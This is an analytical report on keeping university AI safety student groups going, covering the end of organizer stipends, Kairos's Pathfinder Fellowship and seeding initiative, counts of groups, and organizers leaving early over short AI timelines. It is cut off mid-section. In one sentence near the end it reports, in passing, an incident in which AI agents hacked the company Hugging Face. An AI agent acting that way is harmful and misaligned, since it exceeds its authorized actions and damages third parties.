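Only undergraduates who applied by the deadline could still get a stipend, usually until the end of that academic year.

The announcement originally excluded graduate students too. Eli Rose, who wrote it for Open Philanthropy, corrected this on 21 January 2025 and called it an oversight. Rose thought people found it less odd to pay graduate students and that their time was worth more on average. The correction gave AI safety groups another reason to recruit doctoral students as organizers.

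The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) didn't replace the stipends. It thought paying part-time organizers could be valuable, but it lacked the staff to set up a system and shared some of Open Philanthropy's doubts. It hoped to write more about the question by summer 2025, though it's unclear whether it ever did. Open Philanthropy remained the funder of AI safety groups until July 2025, when it handed most of them to Kairos.

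### What the surveys found

Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded. On average, they said stipends made them substantially more motivated and more effective, and increased the hours they worked. Some could organize only if they were paid. Rose described the overall effect as substantive but not enormous.

The same organizers often said that people on campus had a mildly to moderately negative view of stipends, or that they avoided mentioning their pay because they worried about how others would react. The organizers' own views were mixed. Rose also noted that undergraduates in other fields are rarely paid for running a student group.

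Rose did not publish the questions, the number of respondents, or the number who could not have organized without the money. The results also don't separate AI safety organizers from effective altruism organizers, which matters because Zabel had expected the two kinds of group to get different reactions.

The survey probably missed some of the people most affected, such as students who never applied or who left before the funder could ask them. Organizers who answered had a reason to speak well of their own pay, though Open Philanthropy could check some of their claims against what their groups had done. The organizers' evidence about campus opinion was secondhand, and any who hid their stipends for fear of disapproval couldn't know how their friends would have reacted.

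Rose also didn't report whether paid organizers stayed longer or whether their groups found successors more easily. A stipend could make the job more attractive to the next leader, but a paid organizer could also take on so much work that no volunteer would want to replace them.

### Whether appearances were a good reason

Rose wanted organizers to spend their "weirdness points" wisely. People will accept only so many strange ideas from one person, and organizers were already asking fellow students to take some seriously, so Rose thought they shouldn't also have to defend their pay. Rose cited an earlier account by George Rosenfeld, later a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had found that defending spending took up much of his first conversations about effective altruism. The movement was spending more freely when he wrote. Rose thought free food and retreats were also unusual at some universities,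 but worth the awkwardness.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that the decision was a mistake. He argued that if stipends were a cost-effective way to do good, dropping them to look frugal would waste money. It would also leave organizers with a harder question to answer, because they could no longer say simply that the funder paid them because it was worth it. They would have to say that the funder thought it was worth it but stopped because people found it strange. Habryka thought people respect those who keep to their principles, so the decision would eventually harm the groups' reputation.

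Zach Stein-Perlman called this argument circular. Open Philanthropy would be betraying its principles only if it believed the change did more harm than good. If it had counted the damage to the groups' reputation and still concluded that stipends weren't worth it, dropping them was consistent with cost-effectiveness.

Habryka answered that such reasoning could justify almost any misleading statement, as long as the speaker expected good results. The people whose disapproval the funder feared were also the people the club was trying to teach about cost-effectiveness. He thought it would be a bad start to assume that they couldn't understand it.

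(Another commenter suggested that Habryka's criticism reflected a wider conflict between Lightcone and Open Philanthropy's main backer, Good Ventures, but said they knew none of the people involved. Readers can weigh the argument without settling that.)

Habryka's objection is stronger for effective altruism groups than for AI safety groups. A club that teaches people to judge spending by its results looks inconsistent if it gives up useful spending for appearances. An AI safety group hasn't committed to that standard, and its organizers can say they are volunteers. They may be more convincing as volunteers, since a new member might doubt someone who takes an outside funder's money to warn them about AI. But Zabel's 2022 point supports the other side, because pay may look more normal in a field with well-paid jobs. Without separate survey results for AI safety groups, it's hard to say which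 effect was larger.

### Whether stipends were good value

David T, another commenter, questioned whether stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organizers may do more work than volunteers, but perhaps not enough to justify the pay, and no one had shown that the money would do less good elsewhere. He also argued that pay could undermine an organizer's main task of persuading other students to act altruistically.

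The cost of each extra hour of organizing depends on how much organizers would have done unpaid. Suppose someone would volunteer six hours a week but works ten with a stipend of $24 an hour. The funder pays $240 a week and gains four hours, at $60 each. If the person couldn't have organized without pay, the funder gains all ten hours at $24 each. If a fifth of organizers couldn't have organized without pay and the rest would have volunteered six hours, the average gain is 5.2 hours, at about $46 each. The funder's surveys may have contained the figures needed to calculate this, but Rose didn't publish them.

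Habryka had some reason to think the value was high. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that university group funding beat most of their other grants by a wide margin, and Rose said that the funder's view of student groups hadn't changed. But both judgments covered food, events and retreats as well as stipends. Rose thought the other expenses had a better balance of costs and benefits, so the funder could think highly of student groups without wanting to pay their leaders. Habryka acknowledged that he was inferring the funder's view of stipends and might be wrong.

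### Who can afford to organize for nothing

Some critics were more worried about students without much money. Jason, also commenting on Rose's announcement, pointed out that organizing helps people get jobs in effective altruism, where competition is strong. He argued that if only students with family support could afford to organize, the field would lose some of its best candidates. He suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need, at no more than the usual campus wage. The funder, he said, could check whether a student received need-based aid or had given up a paid campus job to organize. David T also wondered whether the funder had considered smaller or means-tested stipends.

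Weronika, who ran an effective altruism group alone, told the Centre for Effective Altruism that her grant was the most important thing that had allowed her to set it up. She didn't consider herself in financial difficulty, but she had expected to eventually need a job to cover her living costs, and didn't think she could combine one with organizing and a degree. She feared that some groups would disappear if organizers weren't paid.

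Other commenters disagreed about how common this was. One guessed that most applicants wanted a reward for their time and could have managed without it. Another replied that paid work is normal for students, so a funder shouldn't look only at severe hardship. That commenter cited a survey of 10,000 British students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week. A student who worked those hours and also organized for ten hours a week would have 24.5 hours of work on top of a degree.

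Most student societies manage without paying anyone, as defenders of the decision can point out, but AI safety groups can demand more of their organizers. The same commenter estimated that committee members in ordinary societies spend two to five hours a week and rarely work alone. UBC AI Safety's autumn program took ten to twelve hours a week, and Oxford's leader ended up with most of the routine work.

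An AI safety group could divide the work among more organizers, as many societies do, so that more students, including those with jobs, could lead without pay. However, a new or struggling group may not have enough committed members to do this. Weronika, for example, was her group's only organizer. The groups that could most easily do without stipends are probably the ones least likely to lapse.

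### Whether groups have lapsed without stipends

None of the groups described so far is recorded as having shrunk or lapsed because stipends ended. SafeAI@Penn apparently became inactive before any stipends there would have run out. The accounts from Oxford, Vancouver and Georgia Tech don't mention organizers leaving over pay. Applications to Georgia Tech's fellowships rose in 2025–26, though it's unclear whether the group's undergraduates had been receiving stipends.

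Published accounts are weak evidence that the decision did no harm, because the groups that publish them tend to be the strong ones. A student who turns down the presidency because of a paid job probably won't write about it, and the group's other organizers may not know that money was the reason.

The effect on any one handover could also be too small to notice. Suppose a group has four possible successors, each with an independent 50% chance of taking over. The chance that at least one does is 94%. If two of them need paid work, and losing stipends cuts each of those two students' chances to 25%, the chance that at least one of the four takes over falls to 86%. Among 70 such groups, that would mean five or six more lapses in a year, which could easily go unreported. After four handovers, though, 55% of groups would still be running instead of 77%.

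A funder with the full list of grantees could test directly whether losing stipends made groups more likely to lapse. Undergraduates lost their stipends and graduate students in AI safety groups did not, so the funder could compare groups led by each before and after 2025. If undergraduate-led groups began to lapse more often and graduate-led groups did not, the loss of pay would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because there are fewer graduate leaders and some undergraduate groups had never received stipends. Kairos also took over most of these groups' funding in 2025, and any change in the support they received may have helped undergraduates more than graduate students.

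It may also be too early to see the full effect. Most of the remaining undergraduate stipends ran out by summer 2025, so 2025–26 was the first full year without them. Many of that year's leaders had joined while stipends were available and already knew they liked organizing. The leaders who took over in spring 2026 were the first chosen after a full year without undergraduate pay, and they had to recruit possible successors that autumn.

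## Kairos and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative: outside help in starting and restarting groups

Undergraduates who took over AI safety groups in spring 2026 could still get an experienced mentor and an events budget, mainly from the nonprofit Kairos, but they could no longer get a stipend. A partner project, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, was looking for students to start groups at universities that had none, including some where an earlier group had lapsed.

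### How support moved to Kairos

Kairos began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In 2023, CEA invited some AI safety organizers into its mentoring program for effective altruism groups. That December, in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned to turn this support into an independent project within about six months. He also wanted to build a library of guides for new organizers, starting from one by Nikola Jurković, who was deputy director of Harvard's group in 2024.

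CEA hired Covarrubias in February 2024 and advertised for a co-founder in April. CEA thought AI safety groups needed more specialized and consistent support than it was giving them. The groups had mostly copied effective altruism groups, whose methods did not all work for AI safety. A separate organization could also reach organizers who had no connection to effective altruism. Neav Topaz became the co-founder, and the pair left to form Kairos at the start of August.

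In *Introducing Kairos*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced that the new organization would run the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which gave organizers three weeks of mentoring before term. Most participants kept their mentor for the whole semester. The program offered advice but not grants, so groups that needed money still applied to Open Philanthropy.

That changed on 22 July 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy had been trying to pass its small grants programs to other organizations but hadn't previously found a clear candidate for this one. It also believed organizers did better with more active support than it could give them.

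Kairos merged the grants and the mentoring into the Pathfinder Fellowship. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, told organizers to expect about as much money as before, under a similar standard. Previously, a group that Kairos turned down for mentoring could still ask Open Philanthropy for a grant, but now Kairos decides on both.

### What a Pathfinder fellow receives

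Students anywhere in the world can apply to Pathfinder if they help lead a university AI safety group or plan to found one. They need to know enough to explain the main worries about AI to a beginner. The autumn 2025 application took about an hour and included a recorded answer to a short question. Each organizer had to apply separately, and Pathfinder (2025) recommended that all of a group's main organizers do so.

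Kairos then pairs each fellow with a mentor, who has typically organized a university group for at least a year. According to Pathfinder, the pair start with three weekly one-hour calls, followed by monthly or bimonthly ones. With monthly calls, that comes to about six hours over an autumn term, roughly what Georgia Tech's pairs of new and experienced organizers spend together.

The fellowship's timing suits a new leader. Someone who takes over in May can apply in July and start talking to a mentor in August, after the old leader has left and before autumn recruitment. It is less helpful for choosing the next leader, because groups usually do that in spring and the fellowship lasts one semester. However, Pathfinder has also taken applications in November, so an organizer may be able to get a mentor for spring too.

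A mentor who raises the subject of succession could prevent several of the mistakes that Antonio found in effective altruism groups. Some leaders assumed that a keen member would take over, and others chose a successor without finding out why that person had agreed. Antonio wrote a meeting template for mentors to discuss these problems, though it's unclear whether Pathfinder's mentors use it. The mentor usually hasn't met the group's members, and can't supply a successor if none of them wants the job.

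Few groups seem to put several organizers through the program. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* lists 65 fellows at 51 universities for autumn 2025, so at most 14 universities had more than one fellow. Some groups may have had other organizers who felt they didn't need a mentor. But if a group's only fellow is also its only leader, the group loses both its leader and its contact with the mentor when that person graduates.

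Each group receives $500 at the start. The fellow then drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos bases longer-term funding on it, covering things like meals, room bookings and computing. This addresses the uncertainty UBC AI Safety faced when it held its launch event before knowing whether it would have any money.

Kairos's payment method also makes one part of the handover easier. Groups without their own legal entity get their money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that acts as their fiscal sponsor. Their organizers spend it with a capped card, whereas Open Philanthropy paid grants into organizers' bank accounts. When an organizer graduates, the money should therefore still be with the sponsor, and the successor needs a card instead of a transfer from a former student. The arrangement doesn't cover the group's other accounts.

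The latest round, publicized in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026), still offered stipends only to graduate students. Event money doesn't help an undergraduate who needs paid work, and it may add to an organizer's hours, since someone has to plan the events.

Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for Pathfinder Support Grants at any time of year. The grants cover a group's general budget or add money for something specific, such as a hackathon. They suit strong groups whose leaders are staying. If the leaders are about to leave, a grant can keep the group looking healthy while nobody outside it asks who will replace them.

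Pathfinder also offers career advice and lists METR, RAND and Redwood among the places where its mentors have worked. This may attract ambitious students to organizing, but it also makes leaving for direct work easier. Kairos wants both results. It supports groups largely because their members and leaders go on to jobs in the field, and it estimates that its most promising participants now get such jobs within months.

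One former participant, João of the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas, believed that his group wouldn't exist without the program. His testimonial is evidence that mentoring can determine whether a group exists, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Kairos chose it for its website.

### Growth and the $50 million award

Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The starting figure probably comes from the early pilot or a small spring round, because CEA recorded 35 organizers from 31 groups in Kairos's first independent round in 2024. Participation has roughly tripled in the two years since that round.

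In 2026, Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund all its work for two years. That work includes the research program SPAR, workshops, a new incubator for nonprofits and a database of promising job candidates, and Kairos doesn't say how much will go to Pathfinder. Most AI safety groups therefore still depend on the same funder as before, though the money now passes through Kairos. The two years will end just before students who start university in autumn 2026 enter their third year, when many of them would be leading groups.

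Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve by the time it announced the award, and it wants eighteen by the end of the year. Some will form a team for student groups. Until now, Kairos has mainly given groups money and a mentor. It also plans to pay regional organizers who each serve several groups, set up residencies in which organizers learn from other groups and help them, and support more student-run events.

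A full-time regional organizer who spent all their time on ten groups could give each one four hours a week, or 60 over a 15-week term, ten times what a fellow gets from a mentor. That would be enough to visit, meet the younger members, and notice when a president is exhausted or has stopped recruiting. The organizer could also keep the group's records and tell a new president who the last one worked with. CBAI's staff can already do this for Harvard and MIT.

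The residencies address a different weakness. A student who has only seen one struggling group may not know what a working leadership pipeline looks like, and could learn by spending time at a group like Georgia Tech's. Kairos hasn't announced how long residencies will last. A residency during term would take an organizer away from their own group, which a team of twelve could probably manage but a team of two could not.

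Both plans still need students who want to lead. Regional organizers could even worsen the shortage of such students if they took over work that students would learn from, as CBAI did with its workshops.

Closer support may bring in more newcomers. In 2024, CEA gave ten of its effective altruism groups a planning retreat, a workshop and mentoring from the summer onward. *Joris P's quick takes* reports that applications to their introductory fellowships averaged 32 per group that autumn, up from 14 a year earlier. CEA had incomplete figures for the earlier year, and it chose the groups itself, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Still, a group with more applicants has more people to choose future leaders from.

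### How the seeding initiative finds founders

Pathfinder helps students who have already decided to run a group. Chin and Rodskog (2026) point out in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that few students reach that decision at a university without a group. They have to learn about AI safety without a group's help, find out that support such as Pathfinder exists, and be willing to start a group alone. Chin and Rodskog believe that many other students could run a group but have never considered it, don't know about the support, or are put off by the work.

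With money from Kairos, Chin and Rodskog launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative on 16 July 2026 to find these students. Both had founded groups, Chin at the University of Virginia and Rodskog at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One of their advisers, Tzu Kit Chan, has started or mentored more than 50 groups.

They look for founders by searching LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and online chat communities about AI safety, and by asking their own contacts. They also ask readers to refer students, even unlikely ones. Students with no interest in AI safety can help too by introducing the team to people on their campus or posting about the project there.

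A possible founder then has an introductory call of about 20 minutes, with no preparation. The team uses it to judge whether the student shares the project's aims, knows enough about AI safety, takes initiative and has time. Chin and Rodskog don't mention asking how many years the student has left, although a founder in their final year, like UBC's, needs a successor almost immediately.

After the call, the team helps the student look for co-founders, build a website, plan the first term, set deadlines and apply to Pathfinder. Time was short in 2026 because Pathfinder applications closed on 28 July, twelve days after the launch, but Penn's two organizers still got in.

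For especially promising groups, Chin, Rodskog or volunteers from other groups may continue to help through the autumn by advising on strategy or doing some of the organizing. This addresses one of the main objections busy students have to founding a group, the time it takes, but only until the volunteers leave. If a group needs twelve hours of organizing a week and volunteers do five, the founder learns to run it with seven hours of work, but a successor without volunteers has to do all twelve. The volunteers also have less time for their own groups.

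### Whether groups with recruited founders are more fragile

A group may be more likely to lapse at its first handover if an outsider persuaded someone to start it. Students who start groups unprompted have shown that they are willing to do the work. Someone who needed persuading may care less about the group or have more competing plans, and may put less effort into finding a successor.

Outside recruiting could also help groups survive. Many capable people never volunteer until someone asks them, and Georgia Tech's organizers make a practice of asking. Outside recruiters can pick younger students and introduce co-founders to each other, so that a group doesn't begin with one leader about to graduate.

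Whether a group lasts after outside help ends probably depends largely on what the outsiders helped with. Founders have to build a website and overcome the fear of starting alone only once, and those who needed help with this could be just as committed a year later as those who didn't. Weekly organizing has to continue for as long as the group does. If outsiders make founding possible only by doing part of that work, the group is likely to struggle when they stop.

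The closest precedent is in the Netherlands, which had one effective altruism student group at the end of 2021 and gained ten more in less than half a year. EA Netherlands' *How to kick-start 10 university groups in 6 months* describes how the national organization did it. Of the 20 founders it found, only four had contacted it about organizing. Five came from its staff's own networks, five through other people and organizations in the movement, and three from a national introductory course. It found the other three by contacting its social media followers.

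EA Netherlands gave the founders regular calls, a retreat and €750 per group. It shifted toward giving them a concrete plan because that made founding a group seem more manageable. Groups could start in about a month. In Eindhoven, a founder first spoke with EA Netherlands on 4 May 2022, and the introductory fellowship began on 6 June. When EA Netherlands wrote about the project, five of the ten groups had finished a fellowship, two were running one and three were still planning. All were to move on to a CEA program that offered a mentor and, at the time, a stipend.

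One reader of the Dutch account, Quinn, was wary of declaring success so early. A similar push in Quinn's city had seemed to work for one semester, but nothing was left of it by the next. Quinn hadn't been involved, but had gathered from graduate students that the Omicron wave of Covid-19 stopped the weekly dinners and the organizers got busy with other projects. The group may have collapsed before any handover.

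Quinn asked for predictions of how the Dutch groups would be doing in 2024. EA Netherlands put the chance that at least seven of the ten would still be active by then at 75%. It's unclear how the forecast turned out. If the groups survived or failed independently, that forecast implies about a 74% chance of survival for each group, or roughly 86% a year over two years. At that rate, a little over half of the groups would last four years.

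Even that optimistic forecast may not apply to American universities. EA Netherlands expected the groups to find new leaders after their founders graduated because student organizations are a large part of Dutch student life and serving on a committee carries some prestige. It had students who wanted to organize before they knew much about effective altruism, the opposite of Oxford's problem.

Chan's record would be better evidence, since he has worked mainly with American groups. Chin and Rodskog don't say in their appeal how many of the 50 or more are still running. They note that people have seldom searched deliberately for founders, so a good comparison between recruited and self-starting founders may not exist yet.

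### What the counts of groups measure

The published counts of AI safety groups vary mainly because they count different things:

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 70 | Groups worldwide |
| Autumn 2024 | 31 | Groups with an organizer in Kairos's first independent mentoring round |
| Spring 2025 | About 50 | University groups in the network Kairos supported |
| Autumn 2025 | 51 | Universities with a Pathfinder fellow |
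| July 2026 | 37 | Top 100 US universities with a group |

The figure of about 50 comes from a Kairos job advertisement and covers the network its mentoring program served. Other groups may have run without Kairos's help, so the drop from 70 doesn't show that 20 groups stopped. The autumn 2025 figure may also leave out groups that get a Support Grant but have no fellow.

Chin and Rodskog compiled the July 2026 count by hand. It covers only the top 100 American universities, so it can't show whether the worldwide total has grown since 2024. The other 63 universities presumably include some that never had a group and some, such as Penn, where one had lapsed.

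None of these counts shows how many groups stopped, and a growing total can hide many lapses, especially if the seeding initiative starts many new groups. Suppose Kairos supports groups at 51 universities one autumn and 80 the next. That could mean 29 new groups and no lapses, or 49 new groups and 20 lapses, in which case only 61% of the original groups survived the year.

Effective altruism groups have a longer statistical record, but it has the same gap. Rethink Priorities' *Local EA Group Organizers Survey 2019* found that about 30 new groups were starting each year, counting only those still active at the time of the survey. If 40 had started each year and a quarter had closed before the survey, the count would still have been 30.

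The closest figure for inactive groups comes from a December 2022 census of effective altruism groups. *Growth and engagement in EA groups* reports that 337 groups answered and 309 described themselves as active, which leaves 28, or 8%. This isn't a yearly lapse rate, because some of the 28 could have stopped long before, and organizers who have left an inactive group have little reason to respond. Even among active groups, an estimated 63 didn't answer.

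Kairos is well placed to produce the missing figure. It has already used an AI agent to search for past participants who now work full-time in AI safety, with staff checking each result, and found about 80. It could search in the same way for every group whose organizers it has mentored since 2024, and record which ones held meetings in each later autumn term. It would need to include the groups that never applied again, since those are the most likely to have lapsed, and count groups with recruited founders separately.

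## Organizers who leave early because they expect advanced AI soon

Organizers who expect AI to replace human researchers before they graduate have little reason to stay, even with a mentor and an events budget. In early 2025, a student organizer called Josh, who probably co-founded UBC AI Safety, wrote *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* for groups whose leaders thought this timeline was likely. He gathered most of the ideas that January at the OASIS 4.0 workshop in Berkeley.

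In June 2022, Abby Hoskin already asked, in a comment on *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022), whether short timelines shouldn't push people from field-building into direct work.

### The argument for a deadline

Josh starts from two forecasts of when AI will be able to do 99% of current fully remote jobs. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036. By January 2025, she was writing that AI was improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks that take human experts several hours. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027. The probabilities Josh lists for him add up to a 50% chance by the end of 2027, 26% between 2028 and 2035, and 24% later.

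Josh argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete by the time AI can do nearly all remote work. If humans still control the AI systems, the systems will be doing the research. On this view, a group's recruits can contribute only until then. He therefore advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could do useful work within two or three years. He also suggests steering technical students who couldn't contribute that quickly toward AI governance, where there is less existing work to learn.

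The date when people will stop being useful in AI safety research is less certain than forecasts of advanced AI suggest. AI companies might still want people to check an AI system's safety research after AI can do most office jobs, or they might automate AI research well before accounting. Recruiting can still be worthwhile if recruits have time to become useful before that date.

Josh writes that the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups have often been the organizers' own, so organizers already doing impactful research should guard their time and not give up full-time research to organize more. They can choose activities that help their work, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. Organizers who aren't doing such research should ask whether they could be within two or three years, and if so, use the group to get there. In a footnote, he warns that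 many areas of safety research are unlikely to matter if advanced AI arrives soon, so doing research isn't always a good reason to cut back on organizing.

He gives no figures for the claim about organizers' careers, but it is plausible. Organizers spend more time on the subject than other members do and meet more of the people who work on it. If running the group prepared them, that could also be an argument for organizing longer. But the most committed students may be the ones who volunteer, and they would have done well anyway.

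One commenter on the post went further than Josh and regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club in college. It had left them less time to build skills for direct work, where they thought they had since had far more impact. They suggested that organizers with shortening timelines put their own careers first if they could have an impact sooner that way. The commenter didn't say what happened to the club.

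### Why Josh would keep the group alive

Josh thinks it "might be important" to keep a group going even if its organizers expect advanced AI soon, because new capable students arrive every year and the forecasts may be wrong. It is also much easier for an organizer to find a successor than for a future student to revive a dead group. Penn's new organizers, for example, spent part of summer 2026 regaining access to the old group's accounts.

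Josh's other reasons apply particularly if AI advances quickly. Universities have helped build social movements before, so a group could be useful for future advocacy. It could also support frightened students, and Josh thinks this could become its most important function as students juggle coursework with the fear that they and everyone they love will die soon. He advises leaders to take visible breaks and make room for personal conversations in meetings. Leaders who feel this urgency may otherwise burn out before they get a job offer.

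His checklist for succession includes:

- written descriptions of each role, the group's passwords and assets, and its past successes and failures
- a transition document from every leader
- successors chosen well in advance, who take on more responsibility gradually
- information that students can find without asking the current leaders

The gradual increase in responsibility is meant to pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. Josh also lists warning signs, such as only one leader knowing something important, or interested students being unable to find out how to apply for a leadership role.

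Most of the checklist helps only once a group has a successor, and some of Josh's other advice could make successors harder to find. He recommends selective courses and small gatherings of people who already know the subject well instead of large events, expecting capable members to attract others like them. But Oxford's group had plenty of capable people and was short of organizers, and a reading group chosen to suit the leader's research won't bring in many first-years. The plan makes a group easy to run this year but may leave it short of leaders two years later.

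A commenter also thought Josh was overstating the advantage of graduate students, since people without much experience in AI safety had often produced some of its best work. If there were only two years to make a contribution, the commenter expected undergraduates to look more promising in many cases. Josh found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve. If the commenter is right, a group doesn't have to choose between recruiting for impact and recruiting future leaders. But undergraduates who can contribute quickly will also attract employers before they have led anything.

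### How the forecasts have moved

Since early 2025, Cotra and Kokotajlo have published forecasts of several other milestones, so their new dates can't simply replace the ones Josh cited.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Remote jobs | AI can do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely | Cotra: about 2036 (made in 2023). Kokotajlo: 2027 (made by early 2025) |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 (both April 2026) |
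| Near-full automation of AI research | Firing all its human technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25% | Cotra: 10% by the end of 2026 (January 2026) |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the world's leading expert in any field at a similar cost | Cotra: 5% by the end of 2026 (January 2026) |

In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for Automated Coder from late 2029, and Lifland brought forward his from early 2032. Their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a slightly weaker standard than Cotra's, also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, the AI Futures Project reported another small shift toward earlier dates. It estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and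 colleagues published in 2025. At 75% of that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Kokotajlo's 2025 forecast for remote jobs still looks too early. Josh had already adjusted the probabilities because 2024 was over, as Kokotajlo recommends. Removing 2025 in the same way and scaling up the remaining probabilities moves the median from 2027 to 2029. Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder concerns only software engineering, so he presumably expects AI to take over nearly all remote work some time after that.

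Cotra's new forecasts in the table come from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and depend on her definitions. She thought it most likely that nothing too extreme would happen by the end of 2026. Soon afterward, in the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her January predictions about software engineering much too conservative. In August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), also in the newsletter, that AI was reaching her task milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think this meant she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes.

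Other forecasters changed their dates in a similar way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares researchers who have published at least two forecasts of roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The comparison is approximate because some of the definitions are a stretch, as FutureSearch admits.

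These reversals make forecasts a poor basis for dropping out, which is hard to undo. In a single quarter, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved by about eighteen months, about as long as many organizers lead a group. A student who considered dropping out in autumn 2025 and again the next spring would have heard the same experts give noticeably different dates.

The dates for Automated Coder aren't Josh's deadline either. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding is only one part of AI research, and that automation of messier work could lag behind by many years. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume companies go as fast as technically feasible. If governments or the companies slow down, human researchers will have longer.

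### Recruits who enter the field within months

Whether recruits can help before advanced AI arrives depends as much on how long they need to have an impact as on when it arrives. When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that the most promising people in its programs would need one to three years. It worried that supporting students would mostly not produce results in time, and considered redirecting much of its effort. Kairos (2026) now estimates around five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led many more people to make risky moves such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs.

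The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% in its research program, SPAR, and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos doesn't define "impact" or publish the data behind the range. The estimate may also be biased toward fast cases, because Pathfinder and SPAR have grown quickly and many participants joined recently. Among people who joined nine months ago, for example, only those who found a job within nine months can be counted so far. Kairos doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

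A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's 2025 retrospective, estimated that a student with no research experience probably needs much longer, at least three years, to reach an organization that does good research. The organizer thought a first research project in a student group could shorten this by about a year. Both estimates could be right, since the shorter one describes a selected minority rather than typical first-years.

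If Kairos is right about the minority, recruiting is more valuable than Josh assumed, even if advanced AI is close. Kairos concluded this and is spending more on student groups. But Pathfinder's fellows are themselves organizers, and the top 30% of the 65 fellows in autumn 2025 would be about 20 people. A fellow who starts in August and has an impact five to nine months later would do so between January and May, around when their group is choosing and training its next leaders. Some may do this through part-time research or policy work while staying in their group, but those who take full-time jobs would have to leave.

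A promising new member who joins an introductory fellowship in September and moves at the same speed would leave between February and June, before leading anything. Under the old estimate of one to three years, the same person could have facilitated for a term and perhaps led for a year.

Employers increasingly want organizers' skills. In April 2026, Kairos argued that AI safety's biggest shortage was now of generalists, people who can run projects, events and organizations, rather than researchers. A student who has run a fellowship for a hundred people has already done some of that work. Generalist jobs at Kairos have a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, and more in some cities, whereas its fellowship pays undergraduate organizers nothing for their time. One job it advertised, in its new student groups team, combines starting groups at new universities with helping top organizers move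 into full-time AI safety work, so the same employee could find a founder for a group and later help that founder leave it.

Growing interest in AI safety may bring in replacements for some of the organizers who leave. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants cited recent events, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The number of strong applicants also rose, but more slowly. If student groups see the same increase, they will have more newcomers each autumn but less time to train them as leaders.

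### Organizers who left and what happened to their groups

The named organizers who left early for direct work mostly came from groups that carried on. Lucy left UBC AI Safety midway through its first year for a fellowship in London, Parv Mahajan went from Georgia Tech's group to METR, and Nick Marsh took leave from Oxford to join the AI Futures Project. There is no sign that any of the three dropped out permanently, and it isn't clear how much short timelines influenced them. Each left behind several other organizers. A group whose only leader dropped out might have more trouble surviving, but such a case would probably go unpublished.

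The Chicago organizer knew of three students there who had dropped out, and thought that those most serious about short timelines tended to drop out. The organizer didn't name the three or say whether they had been organizers, but Chicago's group was still running research projects at the time of the comment. The organizer thought short timelines were much less likely than most other organizers did, and admitted that this might be why they found arguments for longer-term work persuasive.

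If the students who expect advanced AI soonest leave first, those who remain are more likely to expect several more years before it arrives and to think that training successors is worthwhile. A group could therefore lose its most driven organizer and end up with leaders better suited to keeping it going, provided the team is large enough to include people with different views.

Organizers who expect advanced AI soon can also spend more time on their group before they leave it. In *arguments for and against me dropping out*, a Georgia Tech student estimates that they put about 65% of their full effort into courses in their first semester and about 40% in their second, as they began to put organizing and AI safety ahead of coursework. They expected about 15% in the next semester, roughly the effort of taking one class. Dropping out would change their studies much less than it would for most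 students, but the group could lose an organizer.

The student's main reasons for leaving are short timelines, the quality of the teaching, how they think they compare with others, and the time classes take. They also note that they live in Atlanta, while the AI safety community is centered on Berkeley and Washington. Their reasons for staying are their immaturity and current responsibilities. They call their belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and want to think harder about it before deciding.

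One reader suggested an easier degree that might take about 15 hours a week, and described a degree as insurance in case AI takes longer than the student expects. This could also suit the group, because the student would stay on campus and have time to organize. A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan*, an older forum post, supported people who quit to work for an AI safety organization that wanted them, but was warier about students nobody was ready to hire yet. By that test, the Georgia Tech student would first need an offer, since they have no concrete plan beyond generalist work.

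### An extra year of direct work against a group's recruits

Whether an organizer should leave depends partly on what the group would lose. A rough comparison with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter. Suppose an organizer could either start a job in AI safety today or stay with the group for one more year.

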